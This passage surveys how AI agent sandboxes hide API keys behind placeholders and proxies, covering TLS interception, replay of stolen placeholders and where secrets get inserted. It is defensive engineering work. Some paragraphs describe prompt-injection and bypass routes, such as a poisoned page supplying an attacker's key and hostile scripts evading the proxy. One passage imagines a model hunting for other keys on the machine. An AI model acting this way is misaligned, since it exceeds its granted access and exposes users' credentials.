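Docker uses the constant "proxy-managed" as the placeholder for ordinary services. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy chooses the credential by the request's destination and overwrites the authentication header, so it doesn't need to read the placeholder. For secrets that don't fit this scheme, Docker has an experimental option that uses a random placeholder starting with `sbx-cs-`.

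A placeholder can also imitate a real key. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the manual for a tool that supplies programs with secrets, uses `sk_test_` followed by 26 zeros in place of a key for the payment company Stripe, because Stripe's client library checks how a key begins.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, encrypts the secret and uses the result as the placeholder. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* gives the form as oc-sent-v2, then the ciphertext, then ".end". The encryption is authenticated, so OpenClaw can detect a forged or altered ciphertext. For commands the agent runs, an optional proxy checks that the destination is allowed and then decrypts the secret. This proxy also keeps a list of the placeholders it has issued for the current run, and OpenClaw refuses any not on it.

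nono, a sandboxing tool, gives the agent a random token for the session. The agent's software sends this token to the proxy as if it were an API key, and the proxy checks it before adding the real one.

Some systems use no placeholder. E2B adds a header to each matching request outside the sandbox, and Cloudflare (2026) does the same with a small program that the operator writes.

The designs compare as follows, with each product's default settings:

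| Design | Example | Passes a check for a prefix like sk_ | Shows which key it stands for | Must change when the real key does | Admits the holder to the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Daytona | No | No | No | No |
| Readable name | microsandbox | No | Yes | No | No |
| Constant | Docker | No | No | No | No |
| Imitation key | Varlock | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Ciphertext | OpenClaw | No | No | Yes | No, needs a separate password |
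| Session token | nono | No | No | No | Yes |
| None | E2B | No key to check | – | – | – |

### Collisions with ordinary text

A proxy that searches requests for a placeholder could in theory find the same characters in unrelated text and insert a secret there. A long random placeholder makes this too unlikely to matter. nono's token has 256 random bits, so text written without knowledge of the token has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) chance of matching it at any given position. If an agent sent a million terabytes of such text, a match could start at about 10¹⁸ places, and the chance of even one match would be about 1 in 10⁵⁹.

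Half as many bits would be enough. Another sandbox, agentkernel, uses 128 bits, for which the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰.

nono looks for its token only where it expects one, such as the authentication header, so the length matters more as protection against guessing. An attacker who made a million guesses a second for a year would make about 3 × 10¹³ guesses and have a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10⁶³ of finding the token.

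Readable placeholder names turn up in ordinary text. For example, a bug report about microsandbox could easily contain $MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY. This is normally harmless because microsandbox replaces placeholders only in headers by default. If the operator turns on replacement in request bodies, the proxy could put the real key into a bug report sent to an allowed host.

One placeholder can also be the beginning of another. A proxy using simple search-and-replace could substitute the secret for $MSB_API_KEY inside $MSB_API_KEY_2 and send the wrong key followed by "_2". An end marker prevents this, such as the closing bracket in BoxLite's placeholder or the ".end" in OpenClaw's.

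### Format checks

Some client libraries check a key's format before they contact the service. *feat(provider): selective credential passthrough* (laitingsheng, 2026), a proposed change to NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, gives the example of Slack, whose library expects a bot token to start with `xoxb-`. OpenShell's placeholder starts with `openshell:resolve:env:` instead, so the library rejects it without sending a request, and the proxy cannot replace it with the real token.

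The proposal, still open on May 9, 2026, would let operators give the agent the real value of selected keys. This would also help with software that uses a secret to compute a signature, where no placeholder would work. But it would remove the protection from those keys entirely. Slack's format check only requires a string that starts correctly, so an imitation key would be a safer fix there. Earlier drafts included custom formats, but laitingsheng postponed them because handing over the real key covered all the known cases.

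Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes a more careful approach. Varlock uses the operator's placeholder if there is one. Otherwise, it tries to build one from the operator's description of the key, such as a 20-character string starting with sk-. If there is no usable description, it generates a generic string and warns that a client library might reject it, although most tools, including the command-line program curl, accept any string. fnox, another secrets manager, lets the operator set a placeholder starting with ghp_, like a GitHub token.

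Imitation keys can mislead people and models. Stripe's test keys start with sk_test_ and cannot move real money, while its live keys start with sk_live_. An agent that sees the sk_test_ prefix in Varlock's example might conclude that creating charges is safe, even if the proxy inserts a live key. An operator should therefore give the placeholder the same prefix as the real key. Programs that search code for leaked keys may also report an imitation as a real leak. OpenClaw's *Secret Placeholder Conventions* tells documentation writers to avoid realistic prefixes and use strings like example-openai-key-not-real, which is sensible for examples that no software will check.

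### What a placeholder gives away

A readable placeholder in a log shows a developer which key a failed request was meant to use. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* gives this as a reason for the design, along with keeping test output the same from one run to the next. However, an example on microsandbox's website shows msb_placeholder_ followed by characters that don't name the key, so the developer has to look up which secret it belongs to. Docker's constant doesn't distinguish between keys.

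An attacker who gets the log learns the same thing. microsandbox acknowledges that its placeholders reveal which credentials a sandbox has, and relies on blocking requests to unknown hosts to keep this private. Blocking those requests doesn't protect logs that the operator deliberately sends to another company. The loss of privacy is usually small, though, since names like OPENAI_API_KEY appear in the agent's environment whatever the placeholder looks like. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes a similar precaution for placeholders like openshell:resolve:env:API_KEY. If the proxy can't replace a placeholder, it returns an error to the agent rather than let the string end up in a service's logs.

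Deriving a placeholder from the secret is riskier. KeyClaw, a proxy that masks keys in prompts sent to a model provider, builds each placeholder from the secret's first few characters and part of its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the whole secret. An attacker can't recover a long random API key from the hash, but can find a weak password by hashing likely passwords until one matches.

OpenClaw's placeholder has the same weakness as an encrypted card token. Anyone who obtained the encryption key could recover the secret from copies of the placeholder in old logs.

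### Changing the real key

Operators replace keys regularly, or after a suspected leak. If the proxy uses a table to map placeholders to secrets, the secret can change without changing the placeholder. In Daytona, the placeholder stays the same when an operator updates a secret, and every sandbox uses the new value within 30 seconds. Changing a secret is just as convenient in systems without placeholders. E2B looks up the current value for each request, and Cloudflare uses a changed secret immediately.

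With OpenClaw, a new key requires a new ciphertext. OpenClaw copies the secrets when the agent runs its first command, so later changes take effect only in the next run.

A readable name can also change. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* describes placeholders with a revision number, such as `openshell:resolve:env:v<revision>_TAVILY_API_KEY` for the search service Tavily. It warns users not to invent a revision or reuse an old one. NVIDIA also keeps this placeholder out of the agent's generated `.env` files, because an outdated copy there could overwrite the current one.

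Docker applies a key for one sandbox immediately, but it applies a changed global key only to sandboxes created afterwards. An operator who changes a global key after a leak therefore has to recreate the running sandboxes.

Changing the key doesn't deal with a stolen placeholder. In a system like Daytona's, the same placeholder simply stands for the new key.

### Where "phantom token" comes from

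nono's source code calls its session token a phantom token. The term is older than its use for AI agents, and originally referred to a way of keeping personal data away from apps. Curity's *The Phantom Token Approach*, by a company that makes login software, describes it as follows:

1. An app logs in through OAuth and receives an opaque token, a random string that contains no information about the user.
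2. The app sends this token with each request to a company's API.
3. A gateway in front of the API asks the login server what the token stands for. It gets back a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed token that can contain the user's identity and permissions.
4. The gateway replaces the opaque token with the JWT and passes the request on.

The API gets the information it needs without contacting the login server, and the app can't read or leak the user's details. In this description, the phantom is the JWT, because the app doesn't know it exists. In another Curity text, about a module for the NGINX web server, the phantom is instead the opaque token, because it is only a shadow of the user's data. In agent tools, the term has this second meaning and refers to the string that the agent holds.

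In the older design, the gateway accepts the opaque token as a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can call the API as the user until it expires. Some agent placeholders have the same weakness.

### Replaying a stolen placeholder

GitHub rejects a placeholder sent to it directly, so a stolen placeholder is useful only if the thief can send it to the proxy.

A copied Gondolin placeholder is hard for anyone else to use, because the proxy handles traffic from the agent's own virtual machine and the copy doesn't provide a connection to it. Docker's constant placeholder, "proxy-managed", relies on the same kind of separation. The string is publicly known, so sending it doesn't show that a request came from the sandbox, and the operator has to make sure that only the sandbox can reach the proxy.

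A proxy that other programs can reach needs some way to recognise the agent. The placeholder is convenient for this because the agent sends it anyway, but using it to identify the agent makes it a bearer credential for the proxy. Someone who steals the placeholder can't use it directly with GitHub, but can use it to make the proxy call GitHub on their behalf.

nono works this way. The agent sends requests to an address such as http://localhost:PORT/openai/v1/chat, and the proxy uses the first part of the path to choose the service. It checks the session token and adds that service's real key. Without this check, any program that could connect to the port could use the keys. But nono uses one token for all services, so a thief who finds it in a log of OpenAI requests can also use the operator's GitHub key, if the operator has set one up. The operator can limit which kinds of requests each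 service accepts, and these limits apply to the thief as well.

OpenClaw gives the agent's commands a placeholder for each secret and a separate random password for the proxy. A placeholder that appears in a transcript is therefore not enough to use the secret. However, the placeholders and the password are all environment variables, so a thief who gets the full list has everything needed to use the secrets.

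sproxy, a small proxy for coding agents, generates new placeholders for each session. For PostgreSQL databases, it also issues a session token with which the agent's database client logs in to sproxy. sproxy then opens the real connection with the real password. That token admits its holder to the database through the proxy, so it needs the same protection as nono's.

The simplest way to make a stolen placeholder less useful is to let it expire. OpenClaw's proxy password stops working when the agent's run ends, and OpenClaw also closes any open connections. Programs the agent left running in the background lose access too. A thief who finds a transcript a week later gets nothing usable, but expiry doesn't prevent misuse during the run, and the proxy can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

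The proxy can also listen only on the loopback interface, as OpenClaw's does, so that other computers can't connect to it. Someone who steals a placeholder then needs a program on the same machine to use it. An agent under an attacker's control could open a tunnel to the attacker's server and relay requests to the proxy, so the loopback restriction works best together with limits on the agent's network access.

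The strongest remedy is to identify the agent by something it can't read or copy, such as the virtual machine's network connection or a mutual TLS certificate whose private key is held by a helper outside the sandbox. The proxy then accepts each placeholder only from the sandbox it was made for, so a copy won't work anywhere else.

None of these measures stops an attacker who has taken over the agent, because the attacker's requests then come from the right sandbox with the right placeholder.

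### What the model has to get right

A model can usually write `$GITHUB_TOKEN` in a command and let the shell fill in the placeholder, so it doesn't have to copy the placeholder itself. This is the safest method, because a random placeholder can be more than 60 characters long and one wrong character makes it useless.

Accurate copying matters more when the placeholder is in the model's context. KeyClaw, for example, replaces a key in the user's message with a placeholder, which the model may have to repeat in a command. KeyClaw then puts the real key back. It also adds a redaction notice to the prompt, which gives the model a reason not to treat the strange-looking string as a mistake.

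Without such an explanation, a model might treat "proxy-managed" or a row of zeros as a sign that nobody has configured the key. It might then search the computer for another key or ask the user to paste the real one into the chat, which would defeat the purpose of the placeholder. This is most likely after a failed login, even though a wrong host or an expired key can also cause one. An operator can reduce the risk by stating in the model's standing instructions that the placeholder is intentional and that the model should report login failures rather than replace the key. OpenClaw also provides a safer way to ask for a missing secret. The agent names the secret, and the user types it into a masked prompt that bypasses the chat.

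Models also have to keep placeholders out of files that other computers will use. Suppose an agent tests an app in a sandbox, writes the value of OPENAI_API_KEY into a configuration file and commits it. The app works in the sandbox but fails on other computers, where no proxy replaces the placeholder. microsandbox's default placeholder, $MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY, can fail even inside the sandbox. If the agent copies it into a shell script, the shell treats it as a reference to another variable, which is normally empty. The agent should instead write the original variable's name, OPENAI_API_KEY, into the file and let each computer supply its own value.

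According to Varlock, agents routinely quote their own environment variables in the conversation, which they send to the model provider with every call. Varlock gives no figures for this or for miscopied placeholders. By default, it leaves placeholders in request bodies unchanged, so the provider receives only the harmless string. It also records each request that contains a placeholder outside the permitted places, so an operator can count how often this happens with a particular model.

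## Intercepting encrypted traffic

A program in the sandbox encrypts its request to GitHub before sending it, so a proxy that only passes the request along can't find the placeholder and replace it with the real token. Most substituting proxies therefore impersonate GitHub to the program, after the operator has set up the sandbox to accept the imitation. Others have the program send its request to the proxy's own address, and the proxy opens the encrypted connection to GitHub.

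### How TLS protects a request

HTTPS is HTTP sent through an encryption protocol called TLS. The IETF's *RFC 9846*, the July 2026 edition of the TLS 1.3 standard, sets three goals: the client always authenticates the server, only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can change the data unnoticed.

A server proves its identity with a certificate, a file that ties a hostname such as api.github.com to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the file. Every computer has a list of authorities it trusts, known as its trust store. A connection to GitHub starts roughly like this:

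1. The client names the host it wants and sends a number calculated from a random secret.
2. The server sends a number calculated from its own random secret. Each side combines its secret with the other side's number, and both get the same result.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key. The client checks that the certificate names api.github.com, hasn't expired and comes from a trusted authority, and that the signature is valid.
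4. Both sides encrypt everything else with keys derived from the shared result. They add a check value to each piece of data, which exposes any change.

A toy version of the first two steps uses the public numbers 5 and 23. The client picks 6 as its secret, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. The client then divides 19⁶ by 23, the server divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 must find one of the secrets, which is easy here but infeasible at the sizes TLS uses.

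A proxy in the middle could get past this arithmetic by doing one exchange with the client and another with the server. The third step keeps the proxy out because it can't sign as api.github.com without GitHub's private key.

An ordinary proxy therefore doesn't try to read HTTPS traffic. The program asks it for a tunnel with a CONNECT request:

```
CONNECT api.github.com:443 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com:443
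```

The proxy connects to GitHub and reports success. After that, the HTTP standard, as quoted in *METHOD-CONNECT*, limits it to "blind forwarding of data, in both directions". It can identify the traffic's destination and measure its volume. If it changed a single byte, GitHub's server would detect the change and drop the connection.

### Two connections instead of one

A substituting proxy accepts the CONNECT request but doesn't forward blindly. Nous Research describes the steps for iron-proxy, the open-source proxy that its Hermes agent uses, with a request to the AI service OpenRouter:

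1. The program sends iron-proxy a CONNECT request for openrouter.ai.
2. iron-proxy checks its list of allowed hosts. If the host isn't on the list, it returns a 403 error.
3. iron-proxy creates a certificate for openrouter.ai, signs it with a private certificate authority that the operator has set up, and completes the TLS handshake with the program itself. The program accepts the certificate because the sandbox trusts that authority.
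4. iron-proxy decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. iron-proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the real OpenRouter over a second TLS connection.

The agent's connection to the proxy and the proxy's connection to the server use different keys. The proxy holds each request in memory as plain text after decrypting it and before re-encrypting it, which makes the proxy a valuable target for attackers.

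A proxy can also take the hostname from the program's first TLS message. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) describes Stork, a proxy that does this to get around geographic blocks. Stork creates a certificate for that hostname on the spot and uses the same hostname to contact the real server. A hostile program can give different hostnames in different parts of a request, which is called domain fronting. This matters when the proxy limits which servers the program can reach.

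### Checking the real server

The program never receives OpenRouter's certificate. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* warns that the program can verify only its connection to the proxy and has to rely on the proxy to check the server. A proxy that skips this check could send the real key to an impostor. Without the proxy, the program would probably have rejected the false certificate and sent nothing.

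Older security products have a poor record on this. In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured how often antivirus programs and company proxies intercepted web traffic. They could detect interception because each browser opens TLS connections in its own way. If a connection supposedly came from Firefox but offered a feature Firefox had never supported, another program must have opened it.

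The team examined 7.75 billion connections from 2015 and 2016. It found interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of connections to a set of shopping sites and 10.9% of US connections to the network company Cloudflare. Two earlier studies had found rates of 0.2% and 0.4%.

Interception made 65.7% of the intercepted Firefox connections less secure, as well as 26.5% of those to the shopping sites and 45.3% of those to Cloudflare. These figures come from the paper's table of results, but its introduction gives 97%, 32% and 54%. Interception improved the security of 14% of the intercepted Cloudflare connections, mostly where a proxy had better encryption than an outdated browser.

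Durumeric and colleagues also tested twelve company proxies. With default settings, eleven weakened security, and three of these failed to check certificates properly. Microsoft's product didn't check them at all.

Later studies found similar problems. In *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) tested thirteen interception appliances used by companies and found several security flaws. They noted that one device may serve thousands of users. Cloudflare adds in *Monsters in the Middleboxes* that a proxy might trust certificate authorities considered insecure, such as Symantec's.

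Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers*, found 42.75 million intercepted connections in one university's traffic over the year to August 2021. Products from security and network companies accounted for almost 95% of them. The team was filtering out intercepted connections to study something else, so its count can't show whether interception had become more common since 2017.

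All these measurements predate the current proxies for AI agents, and TLS 1.3 has removed the weakest encryption methods. But a proxy can still fail to check certificates. Durumeric and colleagues recommend testing with sites like badssl.com, which serves faulty certificates on purpose. An operator can test an agent's proxy this way by temporarily allowing such a site and confirming that the proxy refuses to connect.

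### Settings inside the sandbox

Programs in the sandbox need to know where to send requests and which authority to trust. No single setting covers all of them, because languages and tools read different variables. Hermes makes the authority's certificate available in the container as a read-only file and sets these:

| Variable | Read by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS_PROXY | curl, Python's httpx, Go | Sends HTTPS requests to the proxy, on port 9090 |
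| HTTP_PROXY | curl, wget | Sends unencrypted requests to the proxy, on port 9091 |
| NO_PROXY | Programs that use the proxy variables | Exempts servers inside the sandbox |
| REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE | Python's requests | Replaces the trusted authorities |
| SSL_CERT_FILE | Python's ssl module, OpenSSL | Replaces the trusted authorities |
| CURL_CA_BUNDLE | curl | Replaces the trusted authorities |
| NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS | Node.js | Adds to the trusted authorities |
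| NODE_OPTIONS | Node.js | Makes Node.js use OpenSSL's trust store |

The ports differ because the version of iron-proxy that Hermes uses handles tunnels and unencrypted requests separately. According to Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals*, a CONNECT request to the wrong port fails with a 400 error.

Inside the sandbox, curl trusts only the proxy's certificate authority, so it would reject GitHub's real certificate if it somehow reached GitHub directly. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, accepts certificates from both the proxy and GitHub. Unlike the other trust settings, NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS adds the proxy's authority to the existing ones instead of replacing them. A Node.js program that opens its own connection could therefore connect to GitHub without going through the proxy.

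Hermes narrows this gap with the NODE_OPTIONS setting, which makes Node.js use the store that SSL_CERT_FILE replaces, but code can still supply its own list of authorities. Nous Research warns users not to run untrusted Node.js code that opens raw network connections in a sandbox whose isolation they depend on. The warning could be broader, since a hostile Python script can also supply its own list or skip the certificate check. Replacing the trusted authorities stops programs from bypassing the proxy by accident, but not on purpose.

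OpenClaw sets one more variable, NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY, so that Node.js's built-in fetch function uses the proxy settings. Hermes doesn't set it, although Nous Research lists fetch among the functions that use HTTPS_PROXY.

Anyone who can change these variables can redirect the agent's traffic. By default, Hermes refuses to start a container if the operator's Docker settings would override them. When Claude Desktop manages the connection to the model provider, Claude Code ignores proxy and certificate settings in a project's files, so a downloaded repository can't redirect the session.

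### Forcing traffic through the proxy

A program can ignore HTTPS_PROXY, and some do so without ill intent. For example, *WAREX* (2025), a system for testing the reliability of web agents, set the proxy variables for Python agents but configured Playwright, a browser-control tool, separately for agents with their own sandboxes. *WAREX* also reports trying a firewall rule that sent all the system's traffic to the proxy.

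An operator can instead block every route except the one to the proxy. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that runs each command with no network access except a socket connected to the proxy. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a similar restriction applied to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. This restriction allows connections to the proxy and to the same machine, and denies all others. A program that ignores HTTPS_PROXY then can't reach the internet, which is safe but may confuse users.

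Redirecting connections avoids that failure. In Sandbox0's *API Key Security for AI Agents*, a firewall rule on the host diverts each connection to the proxy, regardless of the program's settings. The program behaves as if it were connected directly to GitHub and sends no CONNECT request, so the proxy has to get the hostname another way, such as from the first TLS message.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for an AI developer's sandboxes. A component outside the agent's control processes every packet and recreates only the permitted connections. It passes them to a shared proxy through identity-labelled tunnels, so the proxy can attribute each request to its sandbox.

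Redirection doesn't remove the need for a trusted certificate. Sandbox0's proxy decrypts HTTPS requests and encrypts them again, so programs have to accept its certificates even if agent code needs no changes, as Sandbox0 says in promoting its own product. *Sandlock* (2026) makes HTTPS inspection optional for this reason. Without inspection, the sandbox can restrict where encrypted traffic goes but can't see or change what is in it.

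As with a sidecar, a program that bypasses the proxy can send out private files but not the key. OpenClaw therefore treats its general list of allowed hosts as a secondary defence. An operator who also needs to protect the files has to force the program's traffic through the proxy.

### What interception breaks

Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key for a service, even if the computer trusts other authorities. This is called certificate pinning, and it prevents the impersonation that a substituting proxy relies on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists strict pinning as incompatible with interception.

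OpenClaw lets operators list hosts whose traffic the proxy forwards without decrypting it. Programs that pin certificates can then connect to those hosts, but the proxy can't replace their placeholders, so they can't log in unless the operator gives them a real key.

Pinning causes less trouble in browsers. According to Durumeric and colleagues, Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforced pins only for certificate authorities that came with the browser or operating system, not for those an administrator had installed, such as an agent proxy's.

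Programs with their own trust stores need extra setup. Beam's developers added their certificate authority to the system's store and to those of several language runtimes, and configured common package managers. Claude Code normally trusts a built-in list of authorities from Mozilla and the operating system's list. If the user installed it through npm and has a Node.js version older than 22.15, it can't read the system's list and needs the NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS environment variable. Anthropic also provides a setting that turns off compression of request bodies, because some intercepting proxies mishandle compressed ones.

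Newer versions of HTTP can also cause problems. HTTP/2 sends requests in a binary format that a proxy has to support separately. OpenClaw's proxy contacts services using only HTTP/1.1. Most web services accept both versions, but gRPC, a system for calls between programs, runs over HTTP/2. Sandbox0 says its proxy supports gRPC.

HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, a transport protocol that proxies built for earlier versions of HTTP don't intercept. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes blocking UDP port 443, which QUIC uses, so that programs such as Claude Desktop couldn't bypass the proxy. A proxy can also support HTTP/3. Stork receives HTTP/2 from the program and sends HTTP/3 to the server, or falls back to HTTP/2 if it can't establish a QUIC connection within a second. An agent rarely needs HTTP/3, so blocking it is usually easier.

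### Protecting the authority's key

Anyone who has the authority's private key can create a certificate for any website, and programs that trust the authority will accept it. An attacker who also redirects the sandbox's traffic could read the agent's requests and send back forged responses, such as an altered software package. The requests would contain placeholders instead of real credentials, but the attacker could still read the private code in them.

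Installing the authority on a developer's own computer is riskier, because an attacker who obtained its private key could impersonate the developer's bank. Durumeric and colleagues tested for a related problem by checking whether products trusted the authority of Superfish, an unwanted program whose private key had become public. Any product that did would accept certificates forged with that key.

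Hermes keeps the key on the host, in a file that only its owner can read. The authority is valid for ten years and the operator has to replace it by hand, so a thief who copies the key could use it for a long time.

OpenClaw creates a new certificate authority each time its central program, the Gateway, starts. The authority's certificate is valid for ten years, but OpenClaw deletes the authority and its key when the Gateway shuts down. Certificates for individual hosts last one day. OpenClaw sets up only the agent's commands to trust the authority and never adds it to the computer's own trust store.

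Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes the narrowest arrangement. Each sandbox gets its own temporary certificate authority, and the private key stays in a helper process outside the sandbox. A stolen key would work against only that sandbox, and only while it exists. This is the best choice for short-lived sandboxes because the proxy can create an authority automatically.

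### Changing the address instead

Interception is unnecessary if the program can send its requests to a different address. Many client libraries have a base URL setting, which is the address they put in front of each request's path. In Sandbox0's example, the operator sets OPENAI_BASE_URL to `http://localhost:8080/v1`, so the library sends unencrypted requests to a proxy on the same machine. The proxy adds the real key, opens a TLS connection to OpenAI and checks OpenAI's certificate. The sandbox doesn't need a private certificate authority or any trust settings.

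nono uses this method, as does the healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* (2026). There, the agent sends requests for Anthropic's models to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, and a sidecar adds the key and forwards them to api.anthropic.com.

The proxy can also run on another computer. Listen Labs, which uses an agent to make PowerPoint slides, describes this setup in *We Lied to Our Claude Code Agent (to Make it Safe)*. The company gives the agent the dummy key `sk-ant-proxy` and sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to a proxy hosted on Fly.io. This traffic crosses the internet, so the agent uses HTTPS, but the proxy can use an ordinary certificate because it has its own public hostname.

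Because anyone could send requests to this proxy, Listen Labs puts a signed token in its URL. The token works for 45 minutes and only from the sandbox's IP address. Anthropic's software lets users change the base URL, but Listen Labs says it had no way to add its own header, so the URL was the convenient place for the token. The sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic except requests to the proxy. Listen Labs first hosted the proxy with another company, whose firewall blocked the requests because they were full of shell commands and looked like an attack.

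This method works only with programs that let the operator change the address. OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries allow this, as does Claude Code. Listen Labs uses the same approach for LangSmith, a service that records what agents do. But a program with GitHub's address written into its code will call GitHub directly, and a script that a model writes on the spot will probably do the same.

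A program with a base URL setting may not use it for every request. Claude Code checks whether its fast mode is available by contacting api.anthropic.com, even if the operator has set a different base URL. In a sandbox that blocks every host except the proxy, this check would fail. Anthropic tells operators who need fast mode to keep that host reachable through their ordinary HTTP proxy.

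## Writing the real secret into a request

A proxy that can read a request can add the real secret in two ways. It can find the placeholder and replace it, which is called substitution, or it can write the authentication header itself, regardless of what the agent put there. Substitution works in more parts of a request, but it gives the agent some control over where the secret ends up.

### Substitution and header overwriting

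Substitution works like this:

1. The proxy looks up which secrets the request's destination may receive.
2. It searches the parts of the request that it is set to scan, such as the headers, for the placeholders of those secrets.
3. It replaces every copy of a placeholder with the real secret.
4. It forwards the request. If it found no placeholder, the request goes out unchanged.

Header overwriting doesn't involve a search:

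1. The proxy looks for a rule that matches the request's destination and, in some products, its path or method.
2. It fetches the secret and puts it into the format given in the rule, such as "Bearer" followed by the secret.
3. It removes any header of the same name and writes its own.
4. It forwards the request.

With substitution, the agent's software writes the authentication header, so the proxy may not need to know whether a service expects the key in `Authorization` or `X-Api-Key`. Overwriting lets the agent's software ignore authentication, but the operator has to tell the proxy the header's name and format.

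In Docker, this information comes from a configuration package called a kit:

```
domain: api.my-service.com
header: Authorization
format: "Bearer %s"
```

The proxy replaces `%s` with the secret. If the header or format is wrong, the login fails. Docker uses substitution only for its experimental custom secrets, and only in headers that the operator names or that are on a default list.

According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* (updated in September 2026), overwriting rules can also depend on a request's path, method, query string and headers. For example, an operator can have the proxy add a key only to POST requests whose path starts with /v1/. Other requests to the same host still go out, but without the key, unless the operator adds a rule that rejects them.

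Vercel overwrites the agent's header so that code in the sandbox can't log in with a different credential. Otherwise, a poisoned web page could supply the attacker's key for an approved service, and the agent could use it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Overwriting the header sends the files to the operator's account instead. The protection is incomplete if the service also accepts keys elsewhere, such as in the query string.

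The small program that operators write for Cloudflare can look up a key by the sandbox's ID, so each sandbox can use a different key.

Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* offers both methods. It recommends overwriting when the operator knows the complete header, and substitution when a third-party library has to build the header. If both apply to the same header, the proxy replaces placeholders first and then overwrites the result. It scans each header only once, so it doesn't replace placeholder text that appears inside a secret it has inserted.

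Infisical's *Proxied Services*, the July 2026 manual for the company's Agent Proxy, recommends substitution for services that expect the credential outside the headers and for software that requires a key. It adds that agents often refuse to try without a key.

Some services need both methods. Twilio, a service for sending text messages, expects an account ID in the URL and a login in a header. In an example from Infisical's Agent Vault, the agent sends a request to a path containing `/Accounts/__account_sid__/Messages.json`. Agent Vault writes the login header and replaces `__account_sid__` with the real ID.

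Overwriting is better for any service that takes its key in a fixed header, because the agent can't move the secret anywhere else. With substitution, the agent can put the placeholder in any part of the request that the proxy scans, so the proxy should scan as little of the request as possible.

Most of these products insert secrets only into encrypted requests. Daytona explains that the real value would otherwise cross the network in plain text. Alibaba Cloud also modifies unencrypted requests but recommends HTTPS for the same reason.

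### The parts of a request

This made-up request has a token in every place where a service might expect one:

```
POST /bot<token>/search?key=<token> HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <token>

{"api_key": "<token>"}
```

In the first line, the path comes before the question mark and the query string after it. The body follows the blank line. Products differ in where they replace placeholders:

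| Product | Headers | Query string | Path | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gondolin | Yes | Optional | No | No |
| Daytona | Yes | No | No | No |
| Novita (August 2026) | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent Vault (June 2026) | Optional | Yes | Yes | No |

Agent Vault normally overwrites headers, and replaces placeholders in them only if the operator asks for this. It has taken over from the Agent Proxy, which could replace placeholders in request bodies. According to the December 2026 version of Infisical's manual, *proxied services*, users can no longer set up new services in the Agent Proxy.

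Many products insert the secret only into headers, because most services accept a key there and headers are easy to change. They are short and arrive before the body, so the proxy can edit them and then forward the body without reading it. Headers are also safer, because web servers routinely log URLs and a secret inserted into a body may end up in a field that the agent can read back.

The drawback is that some services don't work at all. Telegram requires a bot's token in the path, as in `api.telegram.org/bot<token>/getMe`, so overwriting a header wouldn't help. With Daytona, Telegram would receive `/botdtn_secret_` and the rest of the placeholder, and reject the request.

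NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox ran into this problem. According to OpenShell's *feat(sandbox): extend L7 credential injection*, a proposal on GitHub, Discord and Slack already worked because they take tokens in headers, but Telegram didn't. The proposal recommended replacing placeholders in paths, with two precautions:

- The proxy should refuse a request if it can't replace a placeholder in the path, so that the placeholder doesn't end up in the service's logs.
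- The proxy should reject or escape secrets that contain sequences such as `../` or `?`, which could change the address that the request reaches.

By April 2026, NVIDIA's *manage providers* listed paths and query strings as supported, but not bodies or cookies. The GitHub proposal had postponed support for bodies, partly because nobody seemed to need it. But Nous Research's Hermes agent puts its key for the search service Tavily in a field of the body, so by June 2026 NVIDIA had turned on body replacement for that service.

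According to BoxLite's *secrets and security*, BoxLite replaces placeholders in headers, query strings and bodies but not in paths, so it can't use Telegram either.

#### Special characters

URLs can't contain certain characters directly, so software writes them as a percent sign and a code. BoxLite's example placeholder, `<BOXLITE_SECRET:openai>`, would typically appear in a query string as `%3CBOXLITE_SECRET%3Aopenai%3E`. A proxy that searched only for the original text would miss it. Agent Vault avoids this by restricting placeholders to characters that never need such codes.

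The real secret may need encoding too. An `&` in a password would end a query parameter early, so the proxy has to write `%26` instead. A quotation mark would break a JSON body unless the proxy put a backslash in front of it. Most API keys contain only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols, so this mainly affects passwords.

#### WebSockets

A WebSocket is a connection over which a program and a server can exchange messages for as long as it stays open. It starts with an ordinary HTTP request, called the handshake, so a proxy can replace a placeholder in that request in the usual way. OpenClaw replaces placeholders in the handshake's URL and headers.

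Some services, such as Home Assistant, which controls lights and other household devices, expect the token in a message after the handshake. None of the products in the table replaces placeholders in messages. To do so, a proxy would have to decode each message, replace the placeholder, correct the message's stated length and encode it again. *fix(sandbox): rewrite messaging credential placeholders* (ericksoa, May 2026) proposed this for OpenShell as an option that operators would have to turn on. The proxy would fail the request if it couldn't replace a placeholder.

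### HTTP Basic authentication

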